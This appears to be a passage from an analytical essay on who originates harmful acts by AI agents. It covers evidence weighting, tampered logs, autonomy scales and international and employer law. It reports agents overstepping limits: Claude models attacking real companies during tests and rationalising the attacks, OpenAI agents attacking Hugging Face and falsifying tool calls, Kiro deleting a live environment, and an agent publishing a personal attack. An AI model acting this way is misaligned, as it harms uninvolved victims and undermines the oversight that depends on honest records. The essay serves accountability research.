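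A person who planned to blame the model would probably avoid recorded channels. If such a person would use an unrecorded channel 90 percent of the time, finding no order in the message log would favour the explanation that the model acted on its own by only about 1.1 to 1. Investigators who suspect staging should therefore give the absence of an order almost no weight.

### Several traces from one log

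Investigators can multiply the ratios for traces that seem to show the model acting alone only if the traces are independent, meaning that once they assume one explanation is true, seeing one trace doesn't change the probability of the others. Traces from the same log are often not independent. For example, an agent may write in its reasoning that it has decided to log in, then repeat this in its final message and its memory file. The two repetitions add little evidence beyond the original statement.

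Falsification creates a stronger dependence between entries, because someone who edits one will probably edit the others to match. Suppose a transcript contains three signs that the model acted on its own initiative. Each would certainly appear if it had, but would appear in only 20 percent of genuine records of an ordered act. Each sign therefore favours own initiative by 5 to 1, and if the three were independent, they would favour it by 125 to 1.

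Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a person who gave an order also edited the transcript to include all three traces. The probability of seeing all three after an order is then 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 125, or about 21 percent, and the combined ratio is only about 4.8 to 1. More traces from the same transcript could not raise it above 5 to 1.

A matching copy of the records from the developer makes editing less likely, but it is not a fourth trace to multiply with the others. If it reduced the chance of editing from 20 percent to 1 percent, the three traces would favour the AI's own initiative by about 56 to 1. This figure still assumes that nobody staged the behaviour itself, since a staged run would look the same in both copies.

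### Which checks help most?

Comparing records from different parties is the best protection against altered entries, provided no single party could have changed them all. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's runtime log but not in its transcript, which can indicate tampering. This is a useful quick check, but both files are on the operator's machine, where a careful operator could edit them. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, Hugging Face and OpenAI held their records separately. Hugging Face reported cutting off the attackers on July 13, and OpenAI's transcripts support that date.

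Investigators should look for each logged action in the outside record to test whether it happened. They should then look for each outside event in the log to test whether anything is missing.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents responsibility for keeping records coherent across organisations. That party may be the one under investigation, so someone else needs to keep a second record.

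Investigators can estimate how complete the evidence is by tracing a random sample of messages to their sources. METR could not trace one of the 100 messages it sampled, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5 percent. At that rate, more than 3,000 of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would be untraceable. Investigators looking for a human order should therefore also trace every message the agent read shortly before the act.

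A trace may also fail because the search missed something. In an earlier, smaller set of transcripts, METR traced only 3 of 15 messages about the attack to their writers. OpenAI searched the same transcripts in more detail and traced 6. Investigators can measure how often a search misses orders by planting known orders in a copy of the record and counting how many it fails to find. If it missed 3 of 30, the best estimate of the miss rate would be 10 percent, but the true miss rate could be from about 2 to 27 percent. Ignoring unrecorded channels, the likelihood ratio for finding no order could then be from about 4 to 1 to nearly 50 to 1, so reporting it as exactly 10 to 1 would be much too precise.

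Outside investigators help when they can decide which records to request. OpenAI first gave METR about 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more. After METR reported that it might be missing important events, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200, chosen by a simple text search for agents that had used the board. METR discovered that agents had falsified tool calls only after it received this larger set.

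However, METR was not fully independent. OpenAI set the dates under investigation. METR also acknowledges that it considered whether its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced its drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would face less of this pressure.

### Wording the conclusion

A graded conclusion should have separate grades for execution and origination, because the evidence for one is often stronger than the evidence for the other. Investigators could use a scale like this, with illustrative thresholds.

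| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Established | At least 99% probable, and supported by records that different parties control |
| Probable | At least 80% probable |
| More likely than not | Over 50% but under 80% probable |
| Undetermined | The evidence supports no explanation well enough for a higher grade |

If the starting odds are even, allowing for the possible unrecorded channel in the earlier calculation would lower a finding that the AI acted on its own initiative from "probable" to "more likely than not".

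The condition for "established" follows a proposal by Sardianos and colleagues, who would let investigators name a responsible party only when independent witnesses in separately controlled systems support the claim. With a complete and unaltered record from just one witness, investigators could only describe what the record contains. They argue that naming people on weaker evidence leads to confident mistakes. They would also require investigators to replay the incident before making any claim about its cause, which is too strict when investigators already have an authentic order to commit the act.

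On the illustrative scale, findings for three cases could read as follows.

| Case | Execution | Origination |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's login, if the developer's copy matches and no other channel existed | Established: the agent entered the password | Established: the model introduced the login |
| MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh | Probable: an agent wrote and published it | More likely than not: the model introduced the personal attack |
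| Attack on Hugging Face | Established: OpenAI's agents carried it out | Probable: the agents introduced the plan |

The grades for the Hugging Face attack differ because both companies have records of what the agents did, but only OpenAI held the messages and reasoning in which the plan first appeared. The grade for origination therefore stays at "probable", even though it would be very surprising if OpenAI's staff had ordered the attack.

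When a finding is less certain than "established", the investigator should name the records that could change it, as Zhao recommends for undecidable cases. For the Rathbun attack, the conclusion could read: "An agent probably wrote and published the attack. More likely than not, the model introduced the personal attack without a request from its operator. The operator's messages from before publication and the edit history of SOUL.md could change the second finding."

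## What can records decide when a person gave only a broad goal?

A request for the prices of forty pans doesn't include using a stranger's password. But some goals are so broad that a harmful step could be one way to pursue them. Investigators may then have a complete and genuine record of what the agent did and still disagree about whether the person or the agent came up with the harmful step.

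### Five instructions, one break-in

Suppose an analyst runs a one-person consultancy that advises exporters, and uses an agent to follow foreign governments. The agent finds the login page of a foreign ministry's mail server, logs in with a password from a leaked list, copies 200 messages and sends the analyst a summary of the ministry's planned sanctions. The break-in takes 30 tool calls and 12 minutes. Assume that nobody has altered the record, that no outsider has planted a command, and that only the analyst's instruction differs between versions of this case.

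In every version, the agent executes the break-in and the ministry has not authorised it. The other answers depend on the instruction.

| Instruction | Who introduced the break-in | Did the analyst permit it? | What the analyst knew beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Enter this server" | The analyst | Yes | That the agent would break in |
| "Get the ministry's mail" | The analyst, by implication | Yes, by implication | Almost certainly, that this meant a break-in |
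| "Find out what the ministry plans" | The model | Unclear | No sign of knowledge |
| "Keep us informed about sanctions" | The model, which also chose the ministry | Unclear | No sign at first, but later reports may change this |
| "Find out what the ministry plans. Use public sources only" | The model | No | No sign of knowledge |

With the first instruction, the analyst chooses the target and the act, and the model chooses only the method. The second doesn't mention breaking in, but there is hardly any innocent way to obey it, because ministries don't normally give their mail to consultants. The third doesn't show whether the analyst wanted the server broken into, because analysts carry out such instructions every day by reading speeches, draft laws and news reports. The fourth is even broader and doesn't mention the ministry.

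Lynch and colleagues use two categories for bad behaviour in their simulations, and these cover only part of this range. In "harmful compliance", a model follows a request that is itself harmful, as with the first two instructions. In "agentic misalignment", it acts on its own motivation against the user's instructions, which could describe the fifth. The third and fourth instructions fit neither category, because each request is harmless and does not forbid the break-in.

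Some traces would probably differ. With the first instruction, the transcript would begin with an address the analyst supplied. With the fourth, it should contain the searches that led the agent from sanctions in general to this ministry. With the fifth, the model's reasoning might mention the restriction. None of these differences is certain, and the tool calls and their timing could be identical in all five versions from the first contact with the server onward. In that case, even perfect logs from the ministry could not be used to tell who had the idea.

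The decision therefore depends on a few words. The third and fifth instructions differ by four words, and they would look the same in a log that kept only the first 32 characters of each message, or in a summary such as "user asked about the ministry's plans".

It also depends on what the analyst could expect the agent to do with those words. If the ministry had just published emails under a freedom of information law, "get the ministry's mail" would be an innocent request. But if the analyst had given the agent a list of stolen passwords an hour earlier and asked which belonged to ministry staff, "find out what the ministry plans" would clearly imply a break-in. Investigators should therefore collect the analyst's earlier messages, the tools and passwords the analyst supplied, and the reports from previous runs.

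### What autonomy scales grade

Several published scales grade how independently an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. It treats autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from how capable the agent is. As an example, it describes how an agent with fixed tools would handle the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI, at each of five levels. An investigator can also use the levels as a rough guide to what the record should contain.

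| Level | User's role | Division of work | Human traces to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | Frequent, specific requests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over | Edits to a shared plan |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice | Answers and comments |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or before consequential actions | Approvals and refusals |
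| 5 | Observer | The user can only watch or switch the agent off | Nothing after the first request |

The level is useful for noticing gaps in the record. If the analyst's agent ran at level 2 and the record contains no shared plan, the record is probably incomplete. But the level doesn't show whose idea the break-in was. A level 5 agent told to "enter this server" carries out the analyst's idea without further help. A level 2 agent told to "find out what the ministry plans" may break in on its own while the analyst reads speeches for the other half of the job. Feng and colleagues also count an AI that issues a request as a "user", so even a level 1 agent may have no person directing it.

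An autonomy level describes a system across many tasks. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, and a test that gradually adds user involvement until the agent succeeds at a set share of tasks. An agent that needs approvals to pass this test may still take a particular harmful action without approval. Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none, although the two have different levels.

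The older scales had similar purposes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and mentions the levels of driving automation used for cars. It adopts Feng and colleagues' levels to decide how strictly a company should govern each of its agents. This use is sensible because the company has to decide before the agent has acted. But the names of levels can mislead anyone who compares scales. In one of the scales that *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares, the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, whereas in Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant at level 3.

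Records need a separate entry for what an agent is permitted to do. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) has its own scale, from A0, where an agent may only observe, to A4, where it may act and delegate to other agents. The paper defines these levels independently of the agent's permissions. An agent at A3 acts without approval but only within a bounded grant of authority, so an investigator who knows that the analyst's agent was at A3 still has to find out whether the grant covered mail servers.

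*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closer to assessing a single act because it grades each task rather than the whole system. It describes tasks by features such as how specific the request is, what limits apply, how closely someone monitors the work and whether its effects are reversible. It distinguishes "atomic execution", where an agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task, from "open-ended delegation", where the agent may break up the objective and pursue sub-goals. "Enter this server" is close to atomic execution, while "keep us informed about sanctions" is open-ended delegation. But open-ended delegation doesn't permit every sub-goal, so classifying the task this way still doesn't establish whether the analyst's permission covered a break-in.

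One of their proposals would make such cases easier to decide. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They want agents to step outside that zone when a request is ambiguous, and either challenge the request or ask a person about it. If the analyst's agent had reported that it found nothing in public sources and asked whether to try the mail server, the analyst's answer would have replaced a vague instruction with a clear one and left a dated record.

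### Claude's attacks on real organisations

A dispute about a loosely worded task began on July 30, 2026, with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had been testing whether its Claude models could break into another machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. It told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environments, the machines did have internet access, and the models attacked three real organisations. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January.

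| Model | How it reached a real victim | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain | Concluded that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran | Considered the possibility, then rejected it |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets after failing to reach the fictional one | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |
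| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke its assigned target, then found a third party's machine | Took the machine for part of the exercise |

In its July statement, Anthropic reported no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, wrote that the models "broke out" of an isolated environment, but Anthropic said they used an open connection and never deliberately tried to escape. Forkast accepted that the infrastructure had failed but argued that the models' behaviour told "a more complicated story".

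Anthropic is right about the overall aim, since people had told the models to break in and find the data. The harmful part was attacking organisations that had not agreed to it, and people contributed to that part to varying degrees.

In the Opus 4.7 runs, the test writers had accidentally supplied the victim's name, so a model that followed the text literally could reach the real company without any new idea of its own. But in all four runs, the model recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, and in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Nobody had asked it to attack a target it knew to be real, so from that point the decision to continue was the model's.

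The research model found its victim by scanning, without any human text pointing to it. Mythos 5 had read setup instructions that named a package missing from PyPI, a public software registry, and decided to publish a booby-trapped package under that name. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to get a phone number, and then money to pay for one. It had noted in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the system's date was in 2026.

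The false statement about internet access helps explain these acts and makes them weaker evidence about the models' values, but it was not a request to attack anyone outside the test. In both cases, the model took the harmful step on its own initiative, in the sense used here, even though people had created the conditions for the mistake. The research model chose its victim. Mythos 5 didn't choose the security company whose scanner installed the package, and had never heard of it, but it came up with the idea of publishing malicious software itself.

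Anthropic was less concerned about the fourth case than the others. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, the model had made its task impossible by giving the target a duplicate network address. It tried and failed to exit eight times, and only then looked for other ways to finish. It considered that its new target might belong to an unrelated third party in just 1 percent of its blocks of reasoning.

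Anthropic changed its emphasis between July and September. TechSpot reports that the September post identifies two alignment problems: motivated reasoning about whether the environment was real, and recklessness in pursuing a narrow goal. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently, so this classification may change again.

### Amazon's "user error"

In the second dispute, the two sides mostly answered different questions. The Financial Times reported in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* that engineers at Amazon's cloud division had let its coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes in December 2025. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and one system that customers used was down for 13 hours.

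Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and had prompted no customer enquiries. A role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also called the newspaper's claim of a second such outage entirely false. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made the same error but said that no person had.

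Both accounts could be true. Amazon addressed authorisation when it said that somebody had given the role too much power. The newspaper's sources were describing origination, meaning who decided to delete the environment. Permission to delete an environment is not a request to delete it, just as the shop's permission to run a script was not a request to use what the script found. Amazon's comparison with manual action shows only that the faulty permissions would have let a person do the same damage.

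The engineers' instruction would help decide whose idea the deletion was, but Amazon's statement does not include it. If they wrote "fix this error", the deletion was Kiro's idea; if they wrote "rebuild this from scratch", it was theirs. The approval record could also decide the question. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports an Amazon spokesperson's statement that Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action. If that default was in force and worked, somebody approved the deletion, and the record should contain what Kiro displayed to them. If not, somebody had changed the settings, and the settings should show when. An engineer who approved a clear proposal to delete a live system would have adopted the idea, even though Kiro had suggested it.

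Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. This would reduce the danger from either a careless engineer or an overeager agent, so we can't infer the cause from it.

### Was the break-in foreseeable?

One way to classify acts that follow from a broad goal is to attribute to the person any act they could have foreseen. This test stops people from using vague wording to avoid responsibility. If an analyst knows that the agent usually breaks into servers when public sources run out, "find out what the ministry plans" works as well as an explicit order, and a rule that counted only explicit orders would reward the analyst for not mentioning the break-in. Records can help apply the test, because earlier reports show what the analyst had learned about the agent, and re-runs can measure how often the instruction leads to a break-in.

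The fifth instruction, which told the agent to use public sources only, is a counterexample. Suppose the analyst has read that the agent ignores restrictions in one run out of a hundred. A break-in is then foreseeable, but it would be strange to call it the analyst's idea, though using such an agent may be negligent. In one version of the MJ Rathbun case, Shambaugh similarly calls the attack on him a "predictable (even if unintended)" result of how the operator had configured the agent.

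The test can also fail in the other direction. If an analyst tells an agent to "enter this server", the agent might get in through a previously unknown flaw. The analyst couldn't have foreseen the method but still originated the break-in.

Foreseeability is more useful in a narrower form. Investigators can ask whether the person expected the agent to use the harmful means to do the job, or only knew that it might. The instruction is an implied request for those means if the person expected them, but knowing of the risk isn't enough.

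Even the size of a risk may be hard to work out afterwards. Anthropic's first review found six affected runs among the 141,006 in which Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic does not say how many of those runs had an open connection. If only 600 did (an invented number), the rate among them would be one in a hundred, and the problem would seem more foreseeable. The review also missed a set of transcripts, including the one with the January attack. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious as the four.

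### Did it break a stated limit?

A stated limit is much easier to check, because the investigator can compare the act with the words instead of guessing what the analyst expected. It also records where the person said the delegation ended, before anyone had a reason to shift the blame. An instruction such as "use public sources only" leaves little to dispute, provided the words are authentic and applied at the time. The same is true of the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had told its agents to use only one specified vulnerability.

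The agents in Anthropic's tests had no such limit on where to look, so by this criterion alone their attacks on real companies would count as directed, though nobody at Anthropic had wanted them. The agents were told that they had no internet access, but this was a false description of their environment rather than a limit, and it gave them a reason to treat everything they could reach as permitted. TechSpot reports that Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to state clearly what is out of scope. This should prevent some attacks and will make the remaining ones easier to classify.

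An agent may break a limit because a person told it to, so a broken limit alone doesn't show that the agent acted on its own. Suppose an analyst's standing instructions include "use public sources only", copied from a template, and the analyst then writes "get the ministry's mail, I don't care how". If the agent takes the mail, it breaks the limit by following the analyst's later instruction.

People also cannot list every limit. The analyst who wrote "keep us informed about sanctions" didn't forbid bribing or threatening an official, and few people would think to forbid it. If silence counted as permission, the people who least expected misconduct would be responsible for the most of it.

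### Did the person see reports and let it continue?

The fourth instruction, "keep us informed about sanctions", may run for months, and how the analyst responds to the reports can reveal more than the original wording. Suppose the first report says "internal ministry emails show that new sanctions are due in May". If the analyst replies "excellent, more of this", the next break-in is no longer the model's own initiative. If the analyst says nothing, but reads that line every Monday and leaves the agent running despite having an easy way to stop it, that also shows what they are willing to have done for them. Of the three tests, this one relies most on what the person did.

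It cannot show whether the analyst asked for the first break-in, however, because the analyst learned of that one only afterwards. In a real case, Shambaugh notes that Rathbun's operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. That is a fair criticism, but it isn't evidence that the operator had asked for the attack. If the agent had attacked a second programmer during those days, the operator's inaction would have been much stronger evidence about the second attack.

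The test also requires that the person understood the report. If the agent wrote only "according to ministry sources", the analyst might have assumed the source was a press officer. An organisation that stores a record can find out what is in it but may not yet know. Some of Anthropic's transcripts contained clear statements that a target was real, but nobody at the company noticed the first three incidents until July, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic found the January attack even later.

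Approvals during the run raise the same problem. Users accept 93 percent of permission requests in Claude Code, according to an Anthropic figure cited by the vendor Penligent, so a single acceptance may mean little. Tomašev and colleagues warn against a "moral crumple zone", in which a person is placed in a process mainly to absorb the blame, without real control over the outcome. If a company sends one employee 400 agent reports a day, the employee's failure to object to one of them is poor evidence of consent.

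### Two categories or a profile?

Given these difficulties, investigators could publish a profile that answers each of the four questions separately, instead of sorting acts into "the AI's initiative" and "human direction." Profiles for two of the disputed cases might look like this.

| Question | Opus 4.7's attack on the real company | Kiro outage |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The model | Kiro, according to the Financial Times' sources |
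| Origination | People ordered a break-in and accidentally named a real company; the model chose to continue | Kiro, according to the same sources; the instruction is unpublished |
| Authorisation | None from the victim; Anthropic had set no limits on where to look | The role allowed it, by mistake according to Amazon |
| Knowledge | Anthropic did not know that the connection was open | Engineers let Kiro make changes; whether they saw the plan to delete is unpublished |

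A profile is more useful than a single category mainly because each answer points to a different remedy. Anthropic can close the connection and state the limits, and it can also train its models not to explain away signs that a target is real. If it had to choose a single category, it might do only half of this. A profile also makes it harder to present a partial answer as a complete one. Amazon's "user error" would fill one row of the table, and readers would see that the other rows were still unanswered.

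A profile also has drawbacks. The officials in RAND's exercise had to decide whom to respond to, and they would still have to make that decision after reading a table of four answers. Profiles are harder to count, so a regulator who wanted to know whether agents were acting on their own more often would have to go back to categories. Profiles also require more judgements, which gives reviewers more chances to disagree. If two reviewers have an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing on each question, they will agree on all four only about 66 percent of the time. A company under criticism may also quote only the answer that favors it.

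A profile does not remove the hard decision either. In the ministry example, somebody still has to fill in the origination row for "find out what the ministry plans" from the same few words and evidence about what the analyst expected.

It is better to establish the profile first and then derive a category from it by a published rule. A count of cases of AI initiative can use the rule applied here, which looks only at who introduced the harmful aim or means. The third and fourth ministry cases would then count as the model's initiative unless the surrounding evidence shows that the analyst expected a break-in, and cases with no surrounding evidence would count as undetermined. A court or an insurer could apply a different rule to the same profile without reopening the investigation.

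## How much human direction do legal rules require?

Legal rules differ in how much human direction they require, so the same usage record may settle one legal question and be useless for another. In the kitchenware shop's case, the transcript indicates that nobody asked the agent to use a stranger's password. That would defeat a claim that the employee ordered the login, but it would hardly affect a claim that the shop set up its agent carelessly, because carelessness doesn't require an order. If a government ministry had run the agent, its country could be responsible for the login even if the ministry had forbidden it.

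### When a private person's act counts as a state's

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by a United Nations body of legal experts, is the main statement of the rules for states. A state is responsible for conduct that counts as its own and breaches one of its international obligations. Private people's conduct normally doesn't count as the state's, but Article 8 makes an exception if they were in fact acting on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it has to concern the conduct that caused the harm. For example, a government that hires a company to build a website has not thereby directed the company's break-ins.

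How much control Article 8 requires has been disputed since the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*. Nicaragua had sued the United States over the contras, a rebel force that the United States had largely financed, trained, armed and organised. The Court held that even a decisive role in this support, in choosing targets and in planning operations would not by itself make the contras' killings and kidnappings acts of the United States. For that, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened.

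Some of the Court's reasoning also applies to AI agents. A US congressional committee had reported that the United States could control the contras only by stopping its aid. The Court accepted that this gave the United States potential control, but wanted evidence that it had used that control. By the same reasoning, being able to have a contractor's agent switched off does not give a government control of each of the agent's operations.

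The Court also examined a manual that the CIA had supplied to the contras, which advised "neutralising" local judges and officials. It treated supplying the manual as the United States' own conduct, separate from anything the contras did. A government that wrote the standing instructions for a contractor's agent might likewise be responsible for those instructions but not for everything the agent did afterwards. But the government's authorship would have to be proved. The Court disregarded a second manual because only newspaper reports linked it to the CIA.

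In 1999 the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a lower threshold, "overall control", in the *Tadić* case. Under this test, the state must help plan and supervise a force's military operations as well as pay for and equip it, but nobody has to prove that the state directed each operation. The International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was trying an individual and had to decide which rules of war applied, not whether a state was responsible.

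The International Court of Justice ruled in 2007 on a case that Bosnia had brought against Serbia in 1993. A main question was whether Serbia was responsible for the killing of more than 7,000 men at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court considered overall control too loose a test for state responsibility, though possibly suitable for classifying a war as international. According to the Court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Bosnia had to show that Serbia gave instructions or had effective control in each operation in which violations occurred. Belgrade had supported the Bosnian Serb forces with money and arms and had paid some of their officers, but Bosnia had not proved that Belgrade ordered or controlled the massacre. The Court required "fully conclusive" evidence for so grave a charge, including evidence of the state's link to the killings.

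The Court still found that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent genocide. The leaders in Belgrade had great influence over the killers, could hardly have been unaware of the danger, and did nothing. Evidence of influence and knowledge was therefore enough to establish this breach, but not to make the massacre Serbia's own act.

States also have a more general duty of due diligence. Chatham House (2026) lists it among the rules relevant to hackers who work on a state's behalf, but warns that international law has important limits in restraining them. In an early example, the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and warned nobody. A government that learned a local company's AI agent was attacking foreign hospitals and did nothing might be responsible on similar grounds, whether a person or the agent decided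 on the attack. The evidence would be what warnings the government received and whether it could have acted on them.

### When the state runs the agent itself

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does in its official capacity counts as the state's act. An organ can be a ministry, a court, the army or a junior official. Under Article 7, this is true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In the *Caire* case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Nobody had ordered this, but Mexico was responsible because the officers had used their official status and the means it gave them.

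One reason for the rule is that orders are hard to prove. Spain's government argued in 1898 that without it states would be free to commit abuses, since there was usually "no practical way of proving" whether an official had followed orders. This argument applies at least as strongly to AI agents, because the ministry that runs an agent also holds its prompts and can delete them. Under Article 7, the victim does not have to obtain them.

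Article 5 applies the same rule to private companies that a state's law authorizes to use public powers, such as security firms that guard prisons. Their use of those powers counts as the state's act, even when they have discretion or exceed their instructions. Their ordinary business doesn't, so if a railway company has police powers, the state's acts include its detention of someone but not its ticket sales.

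Suppose country A wants to know what sanctions country B is planning. An agent working on this breaks into the mail server of B's foreign ministry and wipes it. Assume that wiping the server breaches an obligation A owes to B.

| Who runs the agent | What A's officials did | Is A responsible for the wiping? |
|---|---|---|
| A's trade ministry | Told the agent to use public sources only | Yes (Articles 4 and 7) |
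| A company using public powers that A's law gave it | Told the company to use public sources only | Yes (Articles 5 and 7) |
| An ordinary contractor | Told the contractor to wipe the server | Yes (Article 8, instructions) |
| An ordinary contractor | Directed the operation step by step, but told the contractor to spare the data | Probably (Article 8, control) |
| An ordinary contractor | Asked for a report from public sources | Generally no |

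The fourth row follows from the International Law Commission's view that a state with effective control of an operation is responsible for it even if someone ignored a particular instruction. The last row follows from the Commission's view that a state giving lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that the outsiders will carry them out unlawfully. For borderline cases, the Commission suggests considering whether the act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

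In the first row, the agent's prompts and reasoning hardly matter, and B needs only to prove that the ministry was running the agent. They matter more for an ordinary contractor, but they may still not be enough, because they document the contractor's link to the agent, and the dispute is about the contractor's link to the state. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, for example, Anthropic's records contain evidence that human operators chose the targets and approved the break-ins, but the evidence that would decide whether China was responsible lies outside the records of Claude's use. If the operators were Chinese officials, proving their employment would establish that the campaign was China's act. If they were private hackers, calling them "state-sponsored" would not be enough, and someone would have to prove that the state had instructed them or controlled the operations.

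### Is the agent a tool or something like a person?

These rules were written for people who act for a state, and lawyers disagree about how they apply to AI agents. Some treat an agent as a tool. A state is responsible for a missile it fires even if the missile veers off course, and on this view whoever deploys an agent is likewise responsible when it departs from its instructions. Others compare the agent to a helper who was hired to do research and committed a burglary, for which the employer may not be responsible.

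The text of the articles on state responsibility favours treating an AI agent as a tool. Article 8 refers to a "person or group of persons", and under the International Law Commission's commentary, any act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being. An AI agent is not a human being, so the required action has to come from a person, such as the official who starts the agent.

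The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* finds that autonomous cyber operations raise the same core legal issues as other cyber operations, although autonomy makes unintended effects and violations more likely. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* bases its technical finding on whether a system under a state's effective control carried out the operation. Investigators would establish this from code fingerprints, infrastructure and timing. "Effective control" here means control of a machine, which is much easier to prove than the control of human fighters that Nicaragua had to show.

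Treating the agent as a tool does not make its deployer responsible for every consequence. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) describes a growing reliance on effects, causation and foreseeability. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the state's conduct, and the link between them must be direct and foreseeable enough to justify responsibility. A state could therefore accept that the agent was its tool but argue that nobody could have foreseen it wiping a foreign server.

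The strongest support for giving weight to the agent's own decisions comes from a different area of law. In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito and Godsoe (2026) examine when a civilian who launches a cyberattack in wartime loses legal protection from attack. Under Red Cross guidance, one condition for losing protection is that the civilian's act causes the harm in "one causal step". Saito and Godsoe argue that someone who deploys a system of autonomous agents doesn't meet this condition, because the harm comes from decisions the system makes after the person has stopped taking part.

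The guidance also covers people whose contribution is an integral part of a joint operation. Saito and Godsoe think this cannot fill the gap, because it presupposes other human participants whose conduct can be classified separately. They therefore treat the agent's decisions as interrupting the chain from the person to the harm, but don't give the agent a human participant's place in that chain. Their argument is about whom soldiers may target, where a strict test protects civilians. It does not follow that an equally strict test should decide whether a state owes compensation.

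*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) observes that earlier scholarship on attributing cyberattacks assumes that a human operator directs each action. Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" responds to the same problem. It would make states liable for harm done by autonomous weapons because no individual may have had the necessary intent. This would avoid having to decide whether an autonomous weapon is more like a tool or a person, since the state would be liable either way.

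In most of the sanctions example, it makes no difference whether the agent is treated as a tool or as a person. A is responsible for a ministry's agent whether it resembles a missile or a disobedient official. The choice matters when A's officials told an ordinary contractor to run a particular agent with a particular prompt, and the contractor did exactly that. If the agent is a tool, there is a good case that the wiping resulted from conduct A had ordered. If the agent is like a person, it went beyond lawful instructions, and A is generally not responsible.

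The better reading here treats an AI agent as a tool. A human helper who exceeds instructions can be sued or jailed, but an AI agent has no money and cannot be punished. If a state could disown the actions of its contractors' agents by saying they exceeded instructions, it would have a reason to use them for its riskiest work. The comparison with a missile weakens as the task becomes broader, because missiles aren't given open-ended instructions such as "keep us informed about sanctions".

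A record of how specific the person's goal was would help in such cases. Saito and Godsoe classify operations by this specificity on a five-level spectrum, and argue that existing instruments for governing AI neither log nor report it.

### An employer's liability

In common law countries, the oldest rule between private parties for acts that nobody ordered makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. For example, a company normally has to pay if its delivery driver speeds on her round against company rules and hits a cyclist, but normally not if she hits the cyclist after borrowing the van at the weekend to visit a friend.

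Suppose the shop's employee had told the agent to log in with the stolen password. A court could well hold the shop liable, even if its rules prohibited using other people's passwords, because collecting supplier C's prices was the employee's job and benefited the shop. The useful records would be the employee's message, the account and device it came from, and anything showing the employee's assigned work. If the employee had instead used the shop's agent to get into a former partner's email, the same types of record would probably help the shop by linking the act to a private purpose.

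In the original record, the model introduced the login. An agent is not legally an employee, so the shop is liable through its human employee only if that person did something wrong, perhaps by approving a script without reading what it would search for. Otherwise, C would have to argue that the shop itself was careless in setting up the agent.

If courts extended the employer's rule to agents by analogy, C's case would be much easier. The agent used the password to complete the task the shop had given it, so the login would probably fall within the scope of its "employment", and the shop would be liable however careful it had been. Comparing the agent to a person would thus increase the operator's liability, but it would reduce a state's liability if the agent were compared to an ordinary contractor. Anyone who proposes treating agents like people should therefore specify which legal rule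 about people they mean.

### California's AB 316

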